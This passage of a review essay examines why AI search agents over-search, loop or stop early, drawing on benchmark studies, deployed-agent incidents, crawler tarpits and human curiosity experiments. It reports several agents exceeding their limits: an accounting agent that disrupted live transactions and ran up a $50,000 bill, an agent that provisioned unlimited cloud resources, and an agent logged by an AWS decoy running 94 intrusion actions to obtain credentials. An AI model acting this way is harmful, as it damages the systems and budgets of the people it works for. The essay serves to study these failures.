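To test the effect of poor sources, Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with C5, general web text from which they had removed Wikipedia's content. The average TPC of six models rose 3.6 times. They conclude that models search much more when the results are bad, but longer documents would also raise TPC.

The extra searching may have been worthwhile. The models answered 70.1% of the answerable questions correctly with C5, the noisy source, and 71.4% with Wikipedia, compared with about 60% without search. C5 was a poor source for these questions but still useful, and models that gave up on it early would probably have done worse.

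Whether a model abstained depended heavily on what it found. Xie and colleagues call a document negative evidence if it indicates that the question has no answer. For the cinema, this might be an archivist's note that the building's records are lost. The models correctly abstained 89–99% of the time when a search returned only negative evidence, but only 16–20% of the time when it returned none. Negative evidence made up only 13–22% of what they retrieved for unanswerable questions, since people mostly write about what they know. The invented site in the cinema example contains none, so an agent there has to infer that it should give up from going a long time without finding a useful page.

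The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because questions that attract such documents may also be more obviously unanswerable. When the researchers planted ten pieces of negative evidence for every question, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search engine ranked this evidence too low for the models to see. Telling the models they were allowed to abstain raised correct abstention by ten points and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5.

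### Newer models

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Measurements on newer models vary widely. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to work out which item a remark in a conversation referred to. On the tasks it solved, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 6.27 excess tool calls, while Grok-4.1 averaged 0.38 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 averaged 0.25. Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate, so its tendency to make extra calls, though wasteful on some tasks, may help it solve others.

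*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) counted how many new relevant facts each call produced. For GPT-5 and two other agents, the number fell sharply over the first three calls and then fluctuated. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that models often reworded a failed query instead of changing direction. For instance, Claude searched for the release year of "Desertion", then searched for the same title plus "book film movie 2024 2023 2022 2021".

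Besides wasting calls, a bad source can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave four recent models misleading search results on questions they had already answered without a tool. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned 33–40% of their correct answers. The test had only 90 questions, so the differences between the models mean little.

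### Long runs of fresh queries

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, traced what each search contributed. They ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which were enough to answer it, so the researchers didn't need a model to judge usefulness. They called a search productive if it, or the pages the agent opened right after it, turned up a relevant document that was new to the run.

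Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches were unproductive, depending on the agent. These rates are high partly because the average question has only about six relevant documents, while the agents averaged 20 to 32 searches. Even an agent that found all six, one per search, would have found no new relevant documents in 70–80% of its searches.

In a typical run, the last new relevant document arrived between the third and ninth search. GLM 5.1 then usually made one more search, while gpt-oss-120b usually made nineteen. Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but their last new relevant document came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later, so nearly all of the extra searching was unproductive.

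Very little of the needless searching came from agents repeating queries in a loop. Five of the agents issued a nearly identical query twice in a row on at most 1.5% of steps, and gpt-oss-120b did so on 5.0%. On 44–70% of steps, the new query shared few words with the one before. On one question, Kimi K2.6 searched for 90 turns, trying 54 new angles as it guessed at a video game and a life skill, and never found the author it needed. GLM 5.1 answered the same question in 19 turns.

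Kimi K2.6 changed direction in its run to try to find the author, though a run like this could easily be mistaken for attraction to novelty. Such attempts worked well enough most of the time. Agents that changed direction more often were not less accurate, and Kimi, which did so the most, was the second most accurate of the six.

Agents that searched more were not more accurate either. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Failed runs could be long because the questions were harder, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. When some agents were right and others wrong, those that were right had made an average of 14 fewer searches. The researchers interpret long searches as at least as much a result of failure as a cause.

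They also estimate that a limit of twenty searches would have kept at most 86–92% of each agent's correct answers. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that an agent cut off after finding a sufficient document would still have answered correctly. So at least some of the searches that look excessive on average were necessary.

### Rabbit holes, repeated steps and drift

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to label each failure by type. They drew up categories from a sample of logs, then had GPT-5, which could see the correct answers, apply them to every run. They used 403 search tasks from four benchmarks. The following table gives totals for the two models they tested.

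| Label | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit hole | 26 | 5 |
| Stopped too early | 18 | 174 |
| Poor queries | 79 | 67 |
| No error | 198 | 113 |

The "rabbit hole" label comes closest to describing an agent stuck on the cinema site. It applies when an agent spends three or more steps clicking through irrelevant parts of websites, or gets into a loop. Only about 6% of MiroThinker's runs and 1% of GPT-5-mini's received it. Because the label covers both wandering and looping, we can't tell how many of these agents were reading anything new. The label may also miss some cases. GPT-5-mini's runs apparently received one label each, so a run that wandered after a bad query might be labeled only as a bad query.

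Yu and colleagues also examined 100 tasks that required a written report. Open Deep Research, a system running on GPT-5, showed what they call goal drift in 51 of them. A second system, Step Deep Research, did so in only 7, but it made unsupported claims in 80. The goal drift label describes the finished report. Its definition mentions attention to tangential details, but a report can also get the label for ignoring the user's formatting instructions, so the label is a poor guide to how often the agent's browsing went off course.

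Repeated steps are more prominent in systems where several agents work together. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures in such systems in a taxonomy called MAST. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they based it on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three groups of these failures: faults in the system's design, such as missing stopping conditions; misalignment between agents, such as straying from the task; and inadequate checking of results.

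*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates of 15.7% for repeating steps and 12.4% for not recognizing when to stop, compared with 7.4% for straying from the task and 6.2% for stopping too early. These appear to be Cemri and colleagues' figures. They are approximate, because *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages changed between revisions of the taxonomy.

Repeating a step is not always a mistake, since an agent may have good reason to check something again after the situation has changed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found in its own tests that Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

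A missed stop is not always the model's fault. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems that developers reported. One developer complained that ending the receiving agent's run did not end the program. Another reported that a chain of agents stopped after the first one. Both faults seem to lie in the harness, but in a log of the run, an agent might appear to have failed to stop or to have given up.

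### Whether agents misjudge their own searches

*From Inertia to Objectivity* attributes continued browsing to agents' distorted judgment of their own searches. To test this, the researchers collected 245 searches whose result summaries three people had independently judged irrelevant. Each model saw the same summaries both as the results of its own search and as outside reference material. The correct response was to search again instead of opening one of the pages.

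| Model | Searched again after "its own" search | Searched again when results came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% |

Since the results were identical, the difference must come from how the researchers presented them. But the test recorded what each model did next, not whether it thought the results were relevant. The paper's appendix describes agents that kept choosing pages they had already recognized as irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found the same failure to act on a correct judgment with their broken search tool. The copies they questioned had the agent's own searches in their history and still called nearly all of the useless results useless.

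A simpler explanation could also account for part of the gap. A model that has just searched would normally open a result next, while a model that has only been given reference material has not searched yet and would naturally start there. The researchers' other test fits this explanation. On 209 searches where a page was worth opening, the models opened one 95–100% of the time after "their own" search and 86–97% of the time when the results came from outside. The paper attributes this difference to commitment to the earlier query, but it could equally be a habit of opening pages after searching, whatever the results look like.

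Opening a page with an unpromising summary can also be sensible. The researchers' remedy was a filter that judged search results without seeing the agent's history. It sometimes rejected the right page, such as an annual report that contained the figure the agent needed but whose summary gave only the title and date. But removing the filter lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 61.8% to 59.4%, a difference of four questions out of 165.

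Distorted judgment probably does matter when the results look relevant. The researchers read the logs of an agent using GPT-4.1 on GAIA and found that irrelevant results had misdirected it in 24.0% of searches and led it to a wrong conclusion in 13.5% of its sub-tasks. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes a case with newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 found a title that superficially matched its question and kept building on it without enough evidence. GPT-5.5 also followed several wrong leads on that question, but returned to the original clues after each one failed.

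This kind of misjudgment explains why an agent might stay on a site full of plausible local history, but not why an agent would write that a paragraph about a Norwegian river is no help and then search again, five times in a row.

Another explanation, from *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026), is that the agent loses track of its search. When its working memory keeps only a rough version of what it has tried, it may repeat steps or stop before it has finished. This could explain both failures in long tasks. It is less convincing for the broken search tool, where the runs were short and even a written count of useless results didn't help the smaller models decide when to stop.

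### Stopping at the first defensible answer

Yu and colleagues labeled GPT-5-mini as stopping too early in 174 of 403 runs (43%). On XBench-DS, a Chinese-language benchmark, it did so in 75 of 100. MiroThinker did so once on the same tasks. The two models therefore fail in opposite ways, and a rule that made MiroThinker stop sooner would probably harm GPT-5-mini's performance.

The label is rather harsh, though. GPT-5-mini answered 41 of the 100 XBench-DS questions correctly, but GPT-5 marked only 19 of its runs as free of error. At least 22 runs with a correct answer therefore received an error label, and at least 16 of those must have been labelled as stopping early. In those runs, the model may have been lucky or may have had enough information to stop.

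Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, saw early stopping in a more open-ended task. Their agent, running on GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. It tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Adding a paragraph to the prompt with instructions to borrow ideas from other fields made the agent combine several mechanisms earlier, but it did not search for longer.

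The researchers then added a separate program that monitored the agent and could reopen a run after the agent declared it finished. In one case, the agent tried to stop with a formula whose score was indistinguishable from the starting point's, and the program made it continue. In another, the program made the agent try combinations it had missed, but the original formula was still the best available.

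Srinivasan and Paragiri report only a few runs and no overall rate, so their study shows that a strong recent model can stop early, but not how often it does. The second case also shows that early stopping can be harmless, because the extra search found nothing better among the combinations tried.

Early stopping can come from misplaced confidence as well as from too little effort. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was the state bird of Idaho. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighboring country, concluded that the place was in India, and stopped considering other answers, interpreting all the remaining clues to fit. It ran 38 searches before reporting a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 ran 37, checking one American state after another, and answered correctly.

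### What a log leaves out

Most of these studies judge a search by what it found, which the agent could not know when it decided to search. Suppose each search has an independent one-in-five chance of finding a document that would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.5. The expected gain is 0.1, so if any expected gain above 0.05 justifies a search, the agent should keep searching until it finds the document. About a third of such runs will still have found nothing after five searches, and about one in nine will have found nothing after ten. Someone reading the logs of the runs that failed ten times would see ten wasted searches, although each was a good decision.

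Liu and colleagues recognize this problem. In 48–64% of the failed runs, the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question. They describe the long unproductive stretch at the end of these runs as "rational continuation under failed retrieval", since the agent still lacked the answer. For such cases they propose better queries, and they recommend a stopping rule mainly for agents that already have the evidence. After the first sufficient document, 58–74% of later searches added nothing new.

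Even this seems a little generous to the agents. After forty failed queries, an agent should expect less from the next one than it did from the first, and at some point it should abstain. The logs don't include the agent's estimate of its chances at each step, so we can't tell from them whether it had passed that point. We also can't tell whether it would have searched for as long if the results had been less varied.

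Researchers can get some of the missing information by altering the run. Xie and colleagues cut runs short to find out whether the last searches had been necessary, and Srinivasan and Paragiri reopened finished runs to see whether more searching would have helped. With both methods, researchers still judge the decision to stop by its outcome. To judge it by what the agent had reason to expect, they need tasks in which they set the chance of success themselves.

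## Deployed agents, and web pages built to waste a visitor's time

Agents in everyday use have repeated one database query hundreds of times and searched at length for documents that didn't exist, but no incident described here clearly involves attraction to novelty. People have built real websites much like the invented cinema site to trap crawlers. Crawlers are simpler programs than agents, yet they fit the definition of capture better.

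### Searching for sources that do not exist

In June 2025, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*. It describes a product in which a lead agent divides up a user's question and subagents research the parts at the same time. Willison quotes the post's list of early failures in his commentary, *Anthropic*. Some agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, and some were "scouring the web endlessly for nonexistent sources".

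This is over-searching, and it closely resembles the cinema question. New queries probably returned new pages, so novelty might have played some part. The simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for a particular source and couldn't tell when to conclude that it didn't exist. Anthropic's engineers fixed such problems mainly with better prompts. That fits the experiment with the broken search tool, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 answered far more often once the prompt explained the scoring. It doesn't rule out an attraction to novelty, since a clear instruction to stop could override it.

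Anthropic's testers also noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms, which mass-produce articles designed to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. This looks more like attraction to worthless pages, but the agents may just have been taking the top search results, since the better sources ranked lower. Adding advice on judging sources to the prompts helped.

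Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, but its research system also outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, so heavy use of resources was not a fault in itself.

### The same query 254 times

A test at the software company Funnel produced a much clearer failure. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) explains that the company randomly assigned each new task for its data agent to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM was more than twice as fast per model call but took 14% longer per task, because it averaged 19 tool calls to Opus's 11. GLM executed the same successful query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another.

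In one of those runs, the tool displayed only a 20-row preview of the results, and the agent kept rerunning the query to try to get the rest. This is a repetition loop, and the calls after the first presumably returned nothing new. Every call succeeded, so a harness that checked only for error messages would not have detected a problem.

In armincat's view, the model was only partly to blame. Some of the agent's saved instructions referred to tables and fields that didn't exist, and some tool descriptions were ambiguous, but Opus overcame most of these problems.

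The post doesn't give the number of tasks, so it's hard to tell how much of GLM's higher average comes from the two loops. They would account for about seven of its eight extra calls per task if GLM handled only 50 tasks, but less than one if it handled 500, with the rest coming from a general habit of making more calls. Funnel saw similar tendencies in Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 27B, which makes a general habit more likely.

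The source was dull, so an agent can evidently make more than a hundred useless calls without any novelty to attract it.

### One corrupted value

An accounting agent ran up the largest bill of these cases. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, cites Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business, as the source for the incident. Pogorelec (2026) covered the same report for the trade publication Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details below come from Churchill's retelling, so they are second-hand at best.

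A financial-services company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry), and the tool it called to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record and, with no attacker involved, made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in charges. The agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

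This too was a repetition loop, although the agent's attempted corrections may have varied. It apparently kept going because the record was still broken, and Churchill's account contains no sign that it was finding anything new.

The agent made more than four calls a second, which also makes it doubtful that the model chose each one. Funnel measured 7.8 seconds per model call for GLM, and at that rate a model making one decision at a time would make about 460 calls in an hour. Unless the model was extremely fast or many copies were working at once, the software around it probably issued many of the calls without a new decision from the model. If so, the incident is poor evidence about what the model was inclined to do.

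An agent that tried to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network, had a source that was endless for practical purposes. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) discusses how long it would take to scan one block of 2^120 addresses. At a billion addresses a second, it would take about 40 billion billion years. Nearly all of the addresses would be unused, so an agent that tried to cover them would be over-searching a very dull source. InfoQ (2026), however, traces the bill to a single credential that let the agent set up unlimited cloud computing equipment, with no spending limit. A stricter account would have refused the same agent's requests, and the case would have gone unreported.

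### Mazes for crawlers

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, for example to build a search engine or collect training text for language models. The simplest kind keeps a list of addresses to visit. It downloads a page, adds any links it hasn't seen before to the list, and moves on to the next address. If every page on a site links to twenty new ones, each download takes one address off the list and adds twenty, so a crawler that starts with one address has 19,001 waiting after 1,000 pages.

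Nepenthes, a free program, exploits this by generating an endless series of random pages that link only to more such pages, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that the program's pseudonymous author, Aaron, began planning it after Facebook's crawler had made more than 30 million requests to his site. The pages can also contain babble, which is text generated from word statistics and meant to make the crawler's data less useful for training. The claim that crawlers get stuck for months comes from Aaron's own description of the program to its users.

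With Nepenthes, a site's owner adds a link to the maze and waits for crawlers to follow it. *iocaine 2.0.0*, a program modelled on Nepenthes, works with a server that stands in front of the website. The server sends the generated garbage to visitors it classifies as AI crawlers and the normal pages to everyone else.

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced a milder version for websites that use the company's network. Cloudflare had a language model write pages on a wide range of subjects in advance. When it suspects that a visitor is copying a site without permission, it adds links to these pages and hides the links from human visitors. The pages contain real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation, but are unrelated to the site. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking crawlers because blocking alerts their operators, who then try something else.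 The links also help Cloudflare identify crawlers, because no person would follow them four pages deep.

The babble in Nepenthes is noise, so a reward for information gain would protect a simulated agent from it. The same reward would not protect the agent from AI Labyrinth's science pages, which are trivia, like the register of house owners.

A simple crawler is a case of capture, at least by the definition used for agents. It skips addresses it has already visited, which is a crude preference for novelty. Fifty useless pages that link only to each other would occupy it for fifty downloads, but a maze that generates new addresses would hold it until some outside limit stopped it, even if every page had the same text. The new addresses keep the crawler going, but it gets caught because it doesn't check whether a page is useful.

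### An agent in the same maze

A language-model agent reads each page to answer a question, so it can recognize that an article about bacteria won't help it count cinema seats. It normally follows one link at a time instead of saving all twenty for later, and it can go back to its search engine. An agent that works from screenshots would never enter AI Labyrinth's maze because it wouldn't see the hidden links, though one that reads a page's underlying code might see them.

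But a short stay takes more computation for an agent than for a crawler, because the model has to process every page. The text also takes up room in the model's context window. Going four links deep would not show that an agent had been captured, since the sensible agent in the worked example left only after its fourth useless result.

Cloudflare's announcement doesn't include measurements of language-model agents in AI Labyrinth, and Aaron's claim about months is about crawlers. Based on the experiment with the broken search tool, an agent in AI Labyrinth would probably see that the pages were irrelevant and move to another source, where it might still waste the rest of its budget.

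Maze operators could measure this, because a decoy can record whatever a visitor does. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, reported that a decoy server at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, logged an AI agent carrying out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. The agent tried five ways of moving test data and changed its approach as soon as one failed. It had a good reason to stay, because the decoy seemed to offer the passwords and other credentials it was looking for. A visitor trying to answer a question has no such reason to stay in a maze.

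Agents also meet endless streams of new text that nobody designed as a trap, such as the feed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If the harness schedules an agent's visits to a feed like this, its regular return isn't evidence that it prefers novelty. Measuring how many posts it reads beyond what its instructions require, and whether it reads fewer when the posts repeat, would be more informative. Even then, if the owner has only told the agent to take part, it's hard to say which posts are useless.

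### Tools that run up the bill

Other sources waste an agent's resources but still let it complete its task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested hostile tools of this kind on six language models in a simulator. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, the agents wrote about 65 to 658 times as many tokens per query as they did with honest versions of the same tools.

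The task success rate hardly changed, so checking only the final answers would have revealed almost nothing wrong. On one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 98.1% of the time with the benign tools, and with the malicious ones it succeeded while running up the extra cost 96.2% of the time.

The ratio of 658 is so high in large part because the baseline was low. Mistral Large wrote an average of 87 tokens per query with the honest tools and 57,255 with the hostile ones. Llama-3.3-70B wrote even more with the hostile tools, 81,830, but its ratio was only 315 because its baseline was 260. If a hostile tool added 57,000 tokens to a research run that normally took 20,000, the total would be less than four times as large.

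These agents kept calling the tool because they took the extra calls to be part of the task, not because they were drawn to novelty. A source can therefore keep an agent busy at great expense without offering it anything interesting, so a large bill from visiting an unfamiliar website would not be evidence of curiosity.

### Which failures get reported

Funnel's logs are good evidence that a recent model can keep repeating a successful query long after it has stopped being useful. Estimating how often this happens would also require the number of runs in which it didn't. Ten runaway agents in a year would mean a serious fault if companies had run ten thousand agents, but a very rare one if they had run ten billion.

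Some stories lack even an identifiable source. *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) opens with four agents that spent 11 days in a retry loop before anyone noticed, but doesn't name the company they belonged to. Carpenter, writing for a vendor, calls such incidents "a rite of passage" for engineering teams, but one anecdote can't show that they are common.

The reports also overrepresent failures that are expensive and easy to describe. An agent that reads six unnecessary pages and then answers correctly won't make the news, but waste of this kind can add up to more than the waste in the dramatic cases. Eight unnecessary calls on each of 1,000 tasks would total 8,000, more than twenty times as many as Funnel's two loops combined.

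Capture would be especially easy to miss. An engineer can spot 254 identical queries in a log, but an agent that stayed on a site because its pages were new would leave a varied log that looks like diligent research. So the lack of a clear case among these incidents is only weak evidence that capture is rare.

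## How people behave when novelty never runs out

In one experiment, people looking for money in a maze of pictures kept returning to a large region where the pictures came up at random and led nowhere. Some did so even after they had found the biggest prize. This is the clearest evidence that useless novelty attracts anything other than simulated agents with a curiosity bonus. But people also tend to leave activities they can't learn, and novelty is only part of what keeps them scrolling through social media.

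### Fifty pictures that led nowhere

Modirshanechi and colleagues built their maze from 58 pictures and three goals. Each picture appeared above three disks, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. Six pictures formed a path to the goal, and two were traps whose only exit was the start of the path. The other 50 made up the random region, which people entered from the fourth picture on the path. In the random region, two disks led to another picture chosen at random, and the third always led back to the path.

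The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not how the pictures connected. In practice the path always led to the same goal, because the chance of reaching another was about one in 100 million. That goal paid 2 francs to 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs to 19 and 4 francs to 17. After reaching it once, the 2-franc group had good reason to look for a better goal, while the 4-franc group had already found the best one.

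During the first search, people got no sign that they were making progress. From the first half of that search to the second, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about as much. In the four later searches, people with more valuable goals clicked less and spent less of their time in the random region (both correlations were about −0.5), but some of the 4-franc group still explored it. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth, whereas a simulated agent seeking information gain would have learned the region's structure and stopped exploring it.

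Many participants knew the route between the traps and the end of the path, so they were not simply lost. When the researchers later gave them some of the pictures on paper and asked them to draw the connections, at least 75% drew each link on that route, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route correctly.

The attraction may have been stronger than these results suggest. The researchers excluded four people who made more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later searches, because they considered this a sign of inattention. Three of the four had the 4-franc goal. If they were clicking through the random pictures, the analysis left out some of the clearest cases of this attraction.

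A test for capture needs a second source that is just as useless as the random region but duller. The traps come close, since they were equally useless and contained only two pictures. People learned to avoid the traps while spending more time in the random region. But leaving a trap put them back at the start of the path, while leaving the random region put them back at the fourth picture, so they had a good reason to prefer the random region even if they didn't care about novelty.

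### What the models add

To find out what was drawing people in, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to their clicks. In simplified form, each model chooses a disk with

probability ∝ exp(β₁ · Q₁ + β₂ · Q₂)

Here Q₁ is the money expected to follow from clicking the disk, Q₂ is the expected curiosity reward, and the βs are their weights. If the weighted totals for the three disks are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of choosing them are 67%, 24% and 9%. The models differed only in the curiosity reward, which was for novelty, surprise or information gain, or was absent.

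The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty best explained most people's behavior, with information gain second. The novelty model also came first within each of the three reward groups. It predicted over 40% of individual clicks in the first search and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance.

This is good evidence that novelty describes people's behavior better than the alternatives, but weaker evidence about the mental process behind it. The models with a curiosity reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and those based on surprise and information gain roughly reproduced several of the same patterns. The researchers suggest treating the models as summaries of the data, and say they can't be confident that the novelty model reflects the real mental process.

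The supply of new pictures was also limited, but those in the random region stayed relatively novel. In 100 visits there, a person would see each picture only about twice, compared with about 17 times for each of the six pictures on the path.

In an earlier maze without a random region, the same preference was useful. In *Novelty is not surprise*, 12 people searched ten pictures for a single goal. They needed 118 clicks, whereas clicking at random would have taken about 10,000 on average. They kept falling into traps near the start, so the pictures they had seen least were near the goal. The paper found that seeking novelty explained their exploration best. People may have brought this sensible habit into the later maze, where the random region made it a hindrance.

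### Leaving what cannot be learned

Other experiments suggest that people follow learning progress, which should protect them from noise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. The monsters came in four families. In three, a monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, people made 250 more, choosing the family each time.

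The 186 people who could play as they liked spent 23.4% of their guesses on the random family, slightly less than the 25% expected from an equal split. The researchers told the other 196 to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They spent 36.9% of their guesses, or about 92 of 250 each, on the random family, which nobody could learn. They had been given reason to think there was something to find. Anthropic's early research agents, which searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, may have been in a similar position.

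To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value based on two measures:

value = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × learning progress

Learning progress was measured as the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses on that family. Both measures together fitted most people better than either alone.

The researchers then compared two groups of people who preferred harder families. The first group mainly chose families where they made many mistakes, much like a simulated agent rewarded for prediction error, and drifted towards the random family. The second group mainly followed learning progress and spent less time on the random family. In the second group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the first.

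Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, separated the decision to leave an activity from the choice of what to do next. Their 55 participants guessed where three characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They could switch characters whenever they liked and received no reward for guessing well. One character's position was very noisy, another's usual position kept changing, and the third was in between.

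People were more likely to leave a character when their guesses had stopped improving. An increase of one standard deviation in learning progress lowered the odds of switching by about 12%, while novelty had no statistically significant effect. When people chose the next character, novelty influenced them more than expected progress did, though its influence faded during the game. People liked the noisiest character least. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 102 four-year-olds playing a similar game also chose activities that were more novel and offered more progress.

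If novelty affects where people go but not when they leave, it shouldn't capture them. But in Poli and colleagues' game, novelty meant how little someone had played with a character, so no character stayed new as people played with it.

These experiments also gave people feedback that the picture maze didn't. Someone making guesses about random foods finds out about half the time that the guess was wrong. In the maze, people made no explicit predictions, so they got no feedback showing that they were failing to learn. They also had a reason to keep looking, at least until they found the 4-franc goal, because an unexplored picture might have led to a better prize.

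Modirshanechi and colleagues didn't fit a separate model for learning progress, but they also expect novelty to explain behavior in their maze better than learning progress does, because they consider learning progress a form of information gain. None of these experiments combined an endless supply of distinct new things with clear feedback that there was nothing to learn, so they don't show how long a person would stay on the invented cinema site.

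### When to leave a website

Ecologists have studied a similar decision in animals. A bird eating berries finds fewer and fewer on the same bush, but flying to another takes time. The animal should leave when its current rate of reward falls below the average for the whole environment, including travel time. This rule is Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), as explained by Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020) in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*.

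Information foraging theory, which Pirolli and Card set out in 1999, applies the same reasoning to people looking for information. Suppose each page of a website takes a minute to read, and successive pages yield 6, 4, 2 and 1 useful facts. All the sites are alike, and reaching a new one takes two minutes.

| Pages read before leaving | Facts found | Minutes, including travel | Facts per minute |
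|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 | 2.2 |

The best plan is to leave after the second page, for an average of 2.5 facts a minute. The third page would yield two more facts in a minute, but the reader can average more than that by moving on. This calculation weighs staying against what the reader could find elsewhere in the same time, whereas the earlier calculation of when an agent should stop searching subtracted a fixed amount for each query.

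How long the reader should stay at a site depends on how long it takes to reach the next one. The reader should finish all four pages if reaching a new site takes ten minutes, but leave after the first page if it takes no time. So easier travel between sites should make people less patient with each one.

The theorem assumes that the forager knows the average rate. Kilpatrick and colleagues calculate that even an ideal forager, when very uncertain about how much food a patch contains, will stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early. A reader new to a website is in the same position.

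### What an endless feed changes

Unlike the website in the example, a social media feed doesn't run down. The hundredth post may be as interesting as the first, and a flick of the thumb is enough to reach the next one. Kilpatrick and colleagues show that when patches don't run down, the best strategy is to find the richest one and stay there permanently. Someone looking for interesting posts could therefore follow foraging theory perfectly and never stop scrolling.

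Counting useful facts gives the opposite answer. A feed with nothing about the 1911 cinema yields zero from the first post, so a reader who knew this would leave at once. A reader who stays can be following the same rule, and we can't call that reader irrational unless we know they wanted facts.

Pilgrim, Guo and Hills (2021), in *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy*, use information foraging to explain why feeds took this form. They start from an observation that the economist Herbert Simon had made by 1971: when information is plentiful, attention becomes scarce. Publishers then have to compete for it. In their model, readers get value at the rate

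R = u / (s + t)

where u is the average value of an item, s is the time needed to find it and t is the time needed to read or watch it.

Suppose a 15-second clip gives 1 unit of interest and a ten-minute article gives 25. If finding either takes a minute, the clip yields 0.8 units a minute and the article about 2.3. If finding either takes one second, the clip yields 3.75 and the article 2.5. Cutting the search time helps the clip far more because searching had taken up most of the time spent on it. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that this could explain why platforms that offer short items adopted infinite scroll and autoplay.

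Their evidence is more indirect. They measured word entropy, which is higher when a text repeats its words less, and found that it had been rising in American English since about 1900. News and magazines scored higher than books, and social media feeds scored higher still, though they note that combining posts by different people naturally produces varied text.

Pilgrim and colleagues use entropy as a proxy for the value readers get per minute. This can hold only up to a point, because a page of randomly chosen words would have very high entropy and almost no readers. They say only that people maximize information "within limits".

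### Taking the stopping points away

The end of an episode is a natural place to stop watching, but autoplay removes it by starting the next one unless the viewer intervenes. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested this on 76 Netflix users in the United States and found that they watched significantly less with autoplay off. The same shows were available either way, so a change in novelty can't explain the difference.

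In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) tried adding pauses to a feed. They gave 30 students the same 30 posts on an invented social network. Half scrolled freely, and the other half had to react to each post, or press "not interested", before seeing the next.

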